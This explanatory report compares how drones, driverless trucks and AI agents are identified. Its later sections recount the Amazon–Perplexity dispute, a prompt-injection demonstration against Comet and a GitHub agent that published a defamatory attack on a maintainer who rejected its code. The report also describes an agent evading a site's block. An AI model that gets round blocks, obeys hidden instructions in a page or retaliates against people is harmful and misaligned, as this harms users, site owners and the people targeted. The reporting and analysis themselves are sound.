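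Those agencies use a tool called DiSCVR, which connects Remote ID broadcasts with registration and airspace records, according to *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, 2026). An officer can learn who registered a drone and whether it had permission to fly there. The FAA's leaflet emphasises using the tool to rule out legal flights, which could save police a lot of time at a busy event.

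An officer needs a sponsor at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to search DiSCVR directly. According to the FAA, other officers can ask DHS or the FAA's law enforcement programme to search for them. An officer who has a phone app but no access to the registry therefore has to wait for someone else to match the number to a name, and the drone may have landed by then.

In 2024 many police forces could not have used Remote ID. *Drones* (2024), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that the state, local and tribal agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation. The FAA had few resources to help them. It was building the registry tool but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. DHS was building a police app that depended on the tool, and had no timeline either.

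The FAA has since finished the tool. In March 2026 its staff demonstrated the technology to state and local police at a conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, and GAO then closed its recommendation that the FAA develop resources for police. One conference is weak evidence that officers across the country can look up a drone. DHS expected to complete its app by August 31, 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open. The Department of Justice declined to take part in the FAA's tool and has no direct access to its drone records. That is odd, because the FBI is part of the department and trains the local officers who may bring drones down.

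### Fining the pilot

An officer who finds the pilot can report the flight on an FAA questionnaire, and the FAA then decides whether to take enforcement action. The FAA's *Understanding Your Authority* advises officers to end the encounter by telling the person to expect contact from the agency. Under California's notice of noncompliance, an officer also reports and a regulator decides, but the FAA can respond with a fine.

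A pilot who enters restricted airspace without permission may face a fine of up to $100,000, the loss of the drone or federal criminal charges, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that summarised the flight restrictions for the 2026 World Cup. The maximum fine is more than 300 times what Austin charges for passing a stopped school bus, and an individual may have to pay it. Most hobbyists would take that seriously, but it is harder to catch pilots who expect not to be found.

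### Who may bring a drone down

Police cannot pull over a drone as they would a car. Officers may be able to force it down electronically or physically, but for years federal law deterred local police from trying. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) sets out the laws they risked breaking.

| What police might do | Laws they might break |
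|---|---|
| Intercept signals between the drone and its pilot | Wiretap Act and Pen/Trap Statute |
| Jam the drone's signals, feed it false ones or hack into it | Laws on communications systems and satellites, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Disable, destroy or seize it | Laws against destroying or seizing aircraft |

In 2018, Congress exempted the Department of Justice and DHS, but not local police, from some of these laws. The SAFER SKIES Act extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*.

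The two departments set conditions on these powers in an interim rule in July 2026. An officer who only detects and tracks drones, or warns their pilots, can qualify with a free online course and a test. An officer who wants to jam, seize or destroy one must take a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama. *28 CFR Part 124* also requires this officer to hold an FAA remote pilot certificate. People who will work only at prisons can take a shorter course.

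The officer's department must also adopt a policy, have a lawyer review it, and have a senior official sign a plan for each operation. It should normally notify federal agencies 30 days ahead, and it must tell the FAA within five minutes of activating a system that can bring drones down. It must report any action it takes against a drone within 48 hours.

Suppose a city's police hear on Friday that somebody plans to disrupt Saturday's parade with a drone. The rule allows shorter notice when 30 days is not feasible, so a trained team might prepare in time if the federal agencies finish their reviews. But a patrol officer who sees a drone above a crowd, with no certified colleague and no signed plan, has no authority under the Act to bring it down.

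The team at the parade would also need a "credible threat", meaning that the certified officer nearest to the situation must have a reason to think this particular drone is dangerous now. The rule lists possible signs, including flying in restricted airspace, approaching a protected place, ignoring warnings and breaking the FAA's flight requirements. A missing Remote ID broadcast could count under the last of these, but a drone flying over an empty field without broadcasting would hardly justify jamming.

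Even when the threat is credible, the officer must use the least disruptive method that works, and should first warn the pilot if there is time and suitable equipment. The officer must also consider where the drone might fall, since it could hit someone. Superiors may tell the certified officer to hold off, but may not order the officer to act if the officer judges that the conditions have not been met. This is a sensible safeguard, because a commander under pressure at a large event might be tempted to treat every stray drone as an attack.

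Some of these methods may also work badly on a drone that flies itself. Jamming the link to a pilot may do little if the drone is following a stored route without it, and a warning is useless if nobody is monitoring the flight.

The FBI centre gave priority to World Cup host cities and had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, 2026. That is fewer than two officers per agency, which isn't enough to cover every shift. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reported that 29 governors asked in October for more places and regional courses. Later that month, the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar request in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), which called the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck.

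One reason to start slowly is that a badly used jammer near an airport could be more dangerous than the drone. The rule also lets a qualified department help neighbouring departments that lack equipment or training, so a few regional teams could cover many small towns, though they would arrive too late for most unexpected flights. The new powers may be temporary, since local agencies' authority runs only until December 31, 2031, according to the FCC (2026), the federal communications regulator.

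### When no pilot flies the individual drone

Part 107 generally requires a drone to stay within sight of its pilot or observers. A company that wants to fly farther needs a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. The rules would cover uses including deliveries, farming and aerial surveying, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

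By December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline, the FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House office that reviews regulations had been considering it since July 10. Until the rule takes effect, companies still need case-by-case permission for these flights.

AirData, a drone software company, describes Part 107 as being for individual remote pilots and Part 108 as being for organisations. The proposed Part 108 would therefore move responsibility from the person at the controls to the organisation that runs the flights. California takes a similar approach to driverless cars. The change makes sense for a delivery company whose software flies dozens of drones at once, because no employee makes the decisions a pilot would.

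Remote ID is less suited to drones flown by software. The existing rule requires the control station's position to match that of "the person manipulating the flight controls", and there may be no such person. An employee who supervises the flight could be in another state, and knowing their location would be of little use to an officer standing under the drone. The serial number would be more useful, because it could lead to a company that officers can find and that has a business to protect.

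An officer would then need a quick way to reach that company, preferably like California's 30-second telephone line. A broadcast also reaches only receivers within radio range, so it cannot by itself show a police control room a company's whole fleet. Commercial drone companies told GAO that advanced operations need live data over a network. The FAA replied in May 2026 that the final Part 108 rule would provide a path to such data, which gives the police another reason to want the rule finished.

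### Inspecting a truck without a driver

At a normal roadside inspection, the driver hands over a licence and the truck's papers, then presses the brake pedal and switches on the lights so the inspector can check that they work. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. An interviewee in Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Ponders Driverless Truck Enforcement* also raised the safety question of whether an inspector should crawl underneath to look at the brakes while also dealing with the driving system.

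The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets inspection standards for trucks across North America, formed a working group on how to inspect automated trucks. The group reviewed every step of the existing procedure to see which a machine could do, and developed eight options. According to slides from CVSA (2023), it concluded that trucks driven by automated systems were incompatible with current roadside inspections. For trucks at Levels 1 to 3, which still have a driver, it proposed keeping the usual inspection and adding a check of a dashboard light that shows whether the system is working. It developed a new programme for Levels 4 and 5.

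The alliance launched its enhanced inspection programme in October 2022. *CVSA Launches Enhanced Inspection Program for Autonomous Trucks* (Cullen, 2022) reports that the trucking company's employees carry out the inspections after a 40-hour course and an exam. They check each truck before it leaves and again at set intervals on a long trip. Fleet Maintenance reports that each truck must be inspected at least once every 24 hours.

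The record of each inspection includes the names of the trucking company and the inspectors, the plate and vehicle numbers of the tractor and trailer, the truck's weight, and every item on the checklist, according to slides from UGPTI (2025), a transport research institute. The company uploads the record to a shared repository, where it acts as an electronic version of the sticker a truck gets after passing an ordinary inspection.

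While moving, the truck must signal to officers that it passed its inspection, that its driving system is working, and that it is within its operational design domain. If officers receive this information and the system is engaged, the truck can drive past the inspection site. The inspection result depends on a person who checked the truck hours earlier. The other two messages come from the truck's own equipment, so if the driving system has an undetected fault, the truck could still report that the system is working.

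Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, ran a pilot on Texas interstates with the state police and Drivewyze, which supplies connected services to trucks. The pilot tested whether safety information could get from the company to the roadside. Kodiak entered its inspection results into Drivewyze's system, which passed on a sample of the safety data, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The pilot does not show whether the inspections were done well.

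An inspector employed by the trucking company may hesitate to ground a truck, because doing so delays a delivery and may annoy their manager. A state officer has no such worry. But officers inspect ordinary trucks more or less at random, so a worn brake can go unnoticed for a long time. A daily check by a trained employee could easily find more defects than an occasional check by an independent officer. The alliance could settle the question by having officers reinspect some trucks with clean records and publishing how often they find a serious fault.

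The interval between inspections also matters, because a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest. If it averaged 60 mph for 20 hours, it would cover 1,200 miles before its next inspection, and a tyre that was sound at the start could fail on the way.

California has not accepted the electronic message as a substitute for stopping. When the California DMV opened the state to heavy driverless trucks in April 2026, it announced that they must still stop at the highway patrol's weigh stations. Officers there can weigh a truck and inspect its tyres and load without relying on the company's record. Testing the brakes and lights will be harder unless somebody can operate them. But this problem won't arise soon, because each manufacturer must first complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, who can operate them.

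The rule slows trucking companies down and gives them less reason to join the enhanced programme, whose main reward is skipping inspection sites. Still, California is right to begin cautiously with a vehicle that can weigh 40 tons. If inspectors at the weigh stations keep finding that the companies' records are accurate, the state will have good evidence for letting some trucks drive past.

### Missing and false signals

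A drone's serial number helps police find out who is responsible for it but doesn't show whether its motors work properly. A driverless truck's inspection record mainly covers whether the truck is safe to drive. It also names the trucking company, but if the truck runs a red light, the fault may lie with a different company that wrote its software.

The two signals also differ in what happens when they are missing.

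| | Drone's Remote ID | Truck's inspection message |
|---|---|---|
| If the signal is missing | The drone can keep flying, and police have to find the pilot some other way | Officers can direct the truck into the inspection site |
| If the signal is false | Police may pursue the wrong owner | A defective truck may pass the site without a check |
| How officers could detect a false signal | Compare the reported position with the drone they see, and question the registered owner | Stop the truck and inspect it |

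A trucking company has a good reason to keep its truck's transmitter working, because it loses time if the truck isn't transmitting, whereas a drone pilot who switches off Remote ID loses nothing unless somebody catches them. Recreational drones below the weight limit don't have to broadcast, and heavier ones may fly without the equipment in areas the FAA has approved. An officer who sees a drone but receives no signal therefore can't be sure that its pilot has done anything wrong.

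Crenshaw and Roberti point out that people with criminal or disruptive intentions are the least likely to broadcast their drones' identity, so finding those drones takes other equipment. Police can use cameras, microphones and radar without the special authority in the SAFER SKIES Act. It is less clear whether they need that authority for receivers that pick up a drone's other radio signals, because the July rule leaves these receivers off its list of examples. The Chamber wants the government to confirm that stadiums and power plants may use such receivers to locate drones if the receivers don't capture sensitive information. The request is reasonable, particularly because the FAA has proposed that sites seeking a drone ban must be able to receive Remote ID, which is itself a radio signal.

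A false serial number could be worse than none, because it could send police to the home of someone whose drone wasn't flying at the time. The regulations require equipment that makes tampering harder, but the data they require includes nothing that proves the number is genuine, such as the cryptographic signature that some AI agents can show to websites. An officer can check that the broadcast comes from roughly the right place, but can't check the serial number against a drone in the air. Officers should therefore treat the registered owner as a lead, without assuming that the owner is responsible.

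False information about a truck is more dangerous because it can let the truck skip the inspection that would have shown the information to be false. If the company falsified the record or the inspector missed a cracked brake part, the truck passes the site at full speed with a clean report. The record at least names the inspector, so investigators have someone to question after a crash. Random stops would help before a crash, and they would only need to be frequent enough that a company could not count on avoiding them.

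Regulators could also give drone pilots a stronger reason to broadcast their drones' identity. The Part 108 proposal takes this approach with crewed aircraft, requiring those that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace, except when arriving at or leaving an airport. A similar rule for drones might persuade a careless delivery company to keep its transmitters working, but it would have no effect on someone flying phones into a prison, who would keep the transmitter off to avoid being caught.

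## Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site

Like some drone pilots, the American AI company Perplexity had a reason not to identify itself, since Amazon had already said it would not authorise Perplexity's shopping agent to use its store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. The two companies have been in court since November 2025, mainly over whether a visit by the agent counts as an act by Perplexity or by the user.

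### How Comet shops for a customer

The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and made it free that October. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and works like any other browser until the user gives the Assistant a task.

Suppose a customer logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a kettle for under $40. Comet requests a page of kettles from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to click the third kettle. Comet clicks, Amazon returns another page, and the cycle repeats until the Assistant has ordered the kettle.

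According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the appeals court that later heard the case understood the system in much this way. The court found the clearest description in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

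Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer and account. Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, and Comet's was the same as Chrome's. Amazon's engineers had to analyse network traffic to tell the agent from human shoppers, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which summarises Amazon's complaint.

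### A block that lasted a day

The companies had first clashed in November 2024 over a simpler service called "Buy with Pro", which ordered goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers could have trouble returning goods bought through these accounts. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, says that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

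Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the summer of 2025. On August 4 it contacted Perplexity's chief business officer, who denied that Comet was "agentic", according to the complaint. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version of Comet that got past it. Waymo built its cars to stop for the police, but if Amazon's account is right, Perplexity's engineers built the new version of Comet to get around Amazon's barrier.

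After approaching Perplexity's chief executive twice more, Amazon sent the lawyer's letter on October 31 and sued on November 4. It asked the court to bar Perplexity's agents, make the company destroy data it had obtained unlawfully, and award damages. It put its losses at well over $260,000. Amazon also wanted Perplexity to identify every Amazon account that Comet had accessed, which suggests Amazon couldn't reliably identify them itself.

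### The site's permission and the user's

Amazon doesn't object to AI agents in principle, but it says that an agent must identify itself, as Amazon's conditions of use require, and that Amazon may then refuse it. Kaba argues that a site cannot monitor agents, or restrict harmful ones, unless it can detect them. Amazon also complains in the letter that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. For example, Comet does not offer to add a product to a delivery the customer already has coming.

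Perplexity replied on the day of the lawsuit with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". It described the Assistant as the user's own helper, working in their account with their permission, and said that passwords stay on the user's device. Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at a checkout.

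That comparison understates what the Assistant does, since it chooses products as well as types. But the broader argument is somewhat persuasive, because wealthy people have long had human assistants shop for them, and few would say those assistants need the shop's consent as well as their employer's.

Amazon's best reason for wanting to know is security. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides commands in a web page, and an AI model reading the page can mistake them for instructions from its user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions there led it to give the attacker email from the user's Gmail and control of their Perplexity account. On Amazon, similar instructions might make an agent buy goods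 for the attacker or write fake reviews.

The essay doubts that this explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage and Amazon does not sue over those. Stolen credit cards are also an easier way to rob Amazon's customers. Still, a shop that knows an agent is placing an unusual order could ask the customer to confirm it, which it cannot do if it cannot tell the agent from the customer.

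Amazon also has a financial reason to keep agents off its site. It earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay to put at the top of a search. Amazon says in its complaint that advertisers pay for views by humans, so it must detect and remove agents' views before it bills the advertisers. Perplexity says Amazon only wants to keep selling advertisements. Amazon is probably motivated by both security and advertising income, and the income doesn't make the security problem smaller.

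Perplexity has a partial defence for using Chrome's name. Many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers often borrow an established name. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave do this much of the time, and that the string Chrome uses to identify itself mentions Mozilla and Safari. The borrowed name alone is therefore weak evidence of deceit. The August 2025 update is stronger evidence, because by then Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out and had put up a barrier to block it.

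### What the courts decided

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year, which Amazon easily showed.

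| Date in 2026 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | The district court grants Amazon a preliminary injunction | Perplexity must keep its agent out of Amazon's password-protected areas |
| By March 17 | Two appeals judges suspend the injunction | The agent can keep shopping during the appeal |
| August 4 | Three appeals judges cancel the injunction | The case returns to the district court |
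| September 10 | The appeals court rejects Amazon's latest bid | The August ruling stands |

A court can grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, if the company asking for it seems likely to win. District Judge Maxine Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win and granted one. She wrote that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, and gave it a week to appeal. On her reasoning, Amazon keeps the right to decide who uses its computers even when customers share their passwords.

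This fitted an earlier case that Amazon relied on, against Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' social media accounts in one place. Power Ventures kept entering Facebook with those users' permission after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this broke the CFAA, and that "technological gamesmanship" was no excuse once a site had revoked permission. Amazon had also warned Perplexity and put up a block, which Perplexity got past.

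The Ninth Circuit nevertheless sided with Perplexity. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges avoided the question of whose permission counts by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". The customer had used that tool to enter Amazon's site, while Perplexity had only received screenshots and sent back instructions. That did not amount to accessing Amazon's servers, so Perplexity did not need Amazon's authorisation.

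California's law defines access more broadly, but it too applies only to a person who gains or causes access, so Amazon's second claim failed for the same reason.

The judges also worried that, under Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA, customers who asked an agent to shop for them might have committed a federal crime. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in favour of the accused. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

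Amazon's lawyer made a good argument that the customer could not be the only one accessing the site, because the agent would stop if somebody cut its connection to Perplexity in the middle of a purchase. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could keep the agent going by putting a smaller model on the customer's computer. Amazon would presumably dislike that agent just as much.

But the same essay shows why the court's test is fragile too. Perplexity can update Comet remotely, and a less scrupulous company with that ability could use its customers' browsers to visit sites for its own purposes. The traffic would still come from the customers' computers, although none of them had asked for it. A court would then have to ask who chose the action. For the kettle, the customer chose to buy one and Perplexity's model chose which, so it isn't obvious who chose the purchase.

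Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, expects costly disputes over how much a company can do for its users before the law treats the company as the one acting. He compares the ruling with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, that company also gave its customers a tool and then helped them avoid blocks.

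The Ninth Circuit's ruling applies only to the CFAA and to Comet as described in the evidence. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and it added in a footnote that Amazon can still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service". FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court on August 18 to rehear the case, but the ruling still stands.

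Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on September 21, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. A contract claim fits better than a hacking claim because Amazon mainly objects that agents break its conditions of use. Customers have more clearly accepted those conditions than Perplexity has, although Perplexity did run its own Amazon accounts in 2024.

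Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could matter a good deal because the ruling depends on what those servers do. No court appears to have decided the new claims yet.

### What a site can do without a court

The Ninth Circuit refused to order Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site, but it did not require Amazon to let the agent in. A site can still try several ways of keeping agents out without a court order.

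The mildest measure is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. A shop could name a particular agent in the file and list the checkout pages as off limits to it. Nothing happens to a program that ignores the request. Engineers designed the file for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines and similar services. Ordinary browsers don't read it, so a company can argue that an agent working for one customer need not read it either.

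A site can also filter visitors by the name they declare, which works well on agents that identify themselves accurately. But the sender writes the name, and nothing in an ordinary request proves it, so an agent can use a browser's name and an unwelcome program can use the name of a welcome one. A site that blocks only declared agents therefore penalises the companies that disclosed theirs.

Internet addresses are harder to fake. If a company runs its agents in its own data centre, a site can block that centre's addresses. This doesn't help against Comet, whose requests come from the customer's home connection. Blocking that address would also lock out the customer and anyone else in the house.

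Amazon put up its barrier in August 2025, after its engineers had worked out how Comet's traffic differed from a human customer's. A site can look for such differences in how a visitor moves through its pages or in technical details of the browser. It has to keep updating these checks, because each new version of the agent may look different. Mistakes also affect human customers, perhaps including disabled people whose assistive software makes their browsing look automatic.

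Finally, a shop can suspend the customer's account. An agent cannot buy from Amazon without one, so suspension stops it no matter who built it or where it runs. Suspension is also the closest a site can get to imposing a penalty without going to court. But Amazon has good reason to use it sparingly, because it penalises a paying customer who may not know that the site bans agents, while the company that built the agent loses very little.

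A warning is a gentler first step. When Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on September 20, 2026, customers saw a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, Constantin reports. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a declared name, so a determined site with good engineers can sometimes detect an anonymous agent, though a small shop has far fewer means of doing so.

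An Amazon spokesperson defended the block by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits "Buy with Pro", where Perplexity stood between the shop and the customer and placed orders through its own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because the customer has an Amazon account and buys from Amazon directly.

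### How a signed request works

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a system, known as Web Bot Auth, that would make an agent's name hard to fake. Meunier works for Cloudflare, whose network protects and delivers many websites, and Major works for Google. The system uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

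1. The company that runs the agent creates the two keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
3. Its software uses the private key to sign each request that the agent sends.
4. The site that receives the request looks up the public key and checks the signature.

A company can publish one public key that every site can use to identify its agents. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the system, points out that if sites issued passwords instead, hundreds of companies would need separate ones for millions of sites.

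Suppose a service called agent.example requests the page for a kettle on shop.example at noon on December 1, 2026. In simplified form, the request has four parts.

| Part of the request | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Page wanted | Kettle 42 on shop.example | Tells the shop what to send |
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Shows where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input | Covers "shop.example" and "agent.example"; created 12:00:00; expires 12:01:00; key 7; tag "web-bot-auth" | Lists what the service signed, when, and with which key |
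| Signature | A long string of characters | Proves that the holder of the private key signed those details |

The shop sees the tag and gets key 7 from agent.example, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It checks that the minute has not run out and tests the signature against the listed details. If both checks pass, the shop knows the request came from agent.example. It can then send the page, let the agent browse but not buy, or refuse the request.

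An impostor could write "agent.example" in the second part but could not produce the signature. Somebody who copied the whole request could not use it at another shop, because the signature covers the name shop.example, or at 12:05, because it would have expired. Within the minute, though, they might be able to request a different page from shop.example, because this signature does not cover the page, so a careful service would sign the page too.

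Remote ID for drones lacks this protection, but the two systems share a weakness. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so an agent that sends no signature looks like any other visitor, and the site has to rely on watching its behaviour.

Comet's requests would also be awkward to sign, because they come from the customer's computer, and a private key inside a browser that anyone can download would not stay secret for long. Perplexity would have to sign each request on its own servers or give every copy of Comet a separate key.

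Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Meunier (2025) introduced the published keys and the Signature-Agent line to the IETF in May 2025. The current draft dates from June 2026 and expires on December 28 unless somebody renews it. It replaced Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, which carried a notice that the IETF had not endorsed it.

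Companies have begun using signatures before the standard is finished. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and that October the payment company Visa announced a scheme in which shopping agents identify themselves to shops with the same kind of signature. This is useful to payment firms because they need to tell a customer's agent from a thief's program before they approve a purchase.

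### What a signature leaves out

A valid signature identifies the service that sent a request, but not the user who gave the order. If one customer of agent.example buys a kettle with their own card and another buys one with a stolen card, both requests carry agent.example's signature. The shop could complain to agent.example, which may be able to look up the user if it has the records and is willing to help. Amazon also has the customer's account. A site that lets people post under a username may have much less information, so tracing an agent to a person there can be very difficult.

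A signature also doesn't show that the action was lawful, or even that the user wanted it. If hidden text on a product page tricks the agent into ordering ten kettles, the service will sign the requests as usual. The shop would at least know whom to warn, and could pause all orders from that service until the service's engineers fixed the fault.

Signing would not have settled Amazon's dispute either. Perplexity could have given Comet's agent a distinct name at any time, without cryptography. It declined because Amazon had said it would refuse the agent, and a name that nobody can fake would have made refusing it easier.

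### Whether identification would shut out rivals

Perplexity's objection is partly about competition. It said in its blog post that Amazon wanted to sell more advertising now and "partner with AI agents designed to take advantage of users later". A large shop that can identify every agent could admit only those whose owners pay it or agree to show its sponsored products. This might prevent a new company from showing that its agent is better.

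Educated Guesswork makes a broader version of this argument. If a site's terms can require agents to identify themselves and obey a refusal, a site could also ban browsers with ad blockers and sue the browsers' makers for concealing the blockers. It also raises concerns about attestation, which lets a site check what software a visitor is running, because sites could use it to exclude software that users have chosen. Web Bot Auth is less intrusive, since it proves only who sent a request and people's own browsers can ignore it. But it could also exclude independent browsers if sites began to refuse unsigned requests.

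Amazon can reply that shops have always chosen their business partners, and that it has to deal with the fraud and the angry customers when an agent goes wrong. This is a fair answer for most shops, because a customer whose agent is refused can go elsewhere. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, quoted by PPC Land, found that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were keen to work with agents, and the analyst Karsten Weide predicted that blocking them would be "a losing defensive battle". If they are right, Amazon will eventually lose sales because of its policy. But its size weakens that pressure, since an agent that can't shop at Amazon is much less useful to the customer.

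It would help to treat the duty to identify an agent separately from a shop's power to refuse it. A shop has good reasons to know when software is spending a customer's money, and Perplexity has not given a convincing reason for hiding its agent from a site that would treat it fairly. The harm to competition comes from refusals that have nothing to do with safety. Regulators could require the largest shops to publish their conditions for agents, apply the same conditions to their own agents, and give a reason for each refusal. Regulators would then have to judge whether a shop's security reasons were genuine, which is hard to do from outside.

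Small developers could also be shut out. A student who writes a shopping agent can create a pair of keys and publish the public one in an afternoon, but shops that admit only services on an approved list would still block the agent despite its valid signature. Most shops would probably leave such a list to the network that already filters their traffic. A company like Cloudflare could then decide which agents get into thousands of shops.

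## An unidentified AI agent on GitHub

Amazon knew which company had built Comet and could sue it, but in February 2026 the volunteers who maintain matplotlib had to deal with an agent whose owner was unknown. Matplotlib is free software for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and it has about 130 million downloads a month. The volunteers review changes that outsiders propose on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the agent's code, and an attack on him then appeared on the agent's website.

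### A rejected change and an 1,100-word attack

On February 10 an account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, sent matplotlib a pull request, which is a request to accept new code. The proposed change replaced a function that stacks columns of numbers with a faster equivalent. According to Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a partial copy of the public thread, the change cut one operation from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18 and another from 36.47 to 27.67.

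Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) that AI tools had produced a surge of poor submissions, so matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh says that he spent longer describing the task and measuring the speeds than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a person either.

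The attack, dated February 11, was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite. He says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the attack in the pull request thread. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests the attack did some damage before he could respond to it.

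### What is known about the person behind it

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on a person's computer and across the internet with little supervision. A plain text file called SOUL.md sets the agent's personality, and both the operator and the agent can edit it.

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and usually answered its questions in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". According to The Decoder, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and apologised. The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond",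 but the operator probably left out a "not", since this contradicts the rest.

| Claim | Main evidence | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| The account proposed the code and linked to the attack | Public thread | Established |
| Software was running the account | Activity at regular intervals, day and night | Very likely |
| The person who came forward controlled the agent's website | They posted their statement there | Established, but not who they are |
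| Nobody ordered or approved the attack | The operator's word, and how quickly the agent worked | Inferred |
| The personality file led to the attack | The file's combative wording | Inferred |

Shambaugh used GitHub's activity data to show that the account was active for 59 hours without a long break, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand. But the data doesn't show that the agent acted without orders, because the operator could have sent it a message at any point in those 59 hours.

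Shambaugh's personal estimate is 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He notes that the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts have straight apostrophes. This helps show who wrote each text, but not whether the operator asked for the attack. He also gives reasons to doubt the operator's account, since the operator stayed anonymous, waited six days and could have made up both the statement and the personality file.

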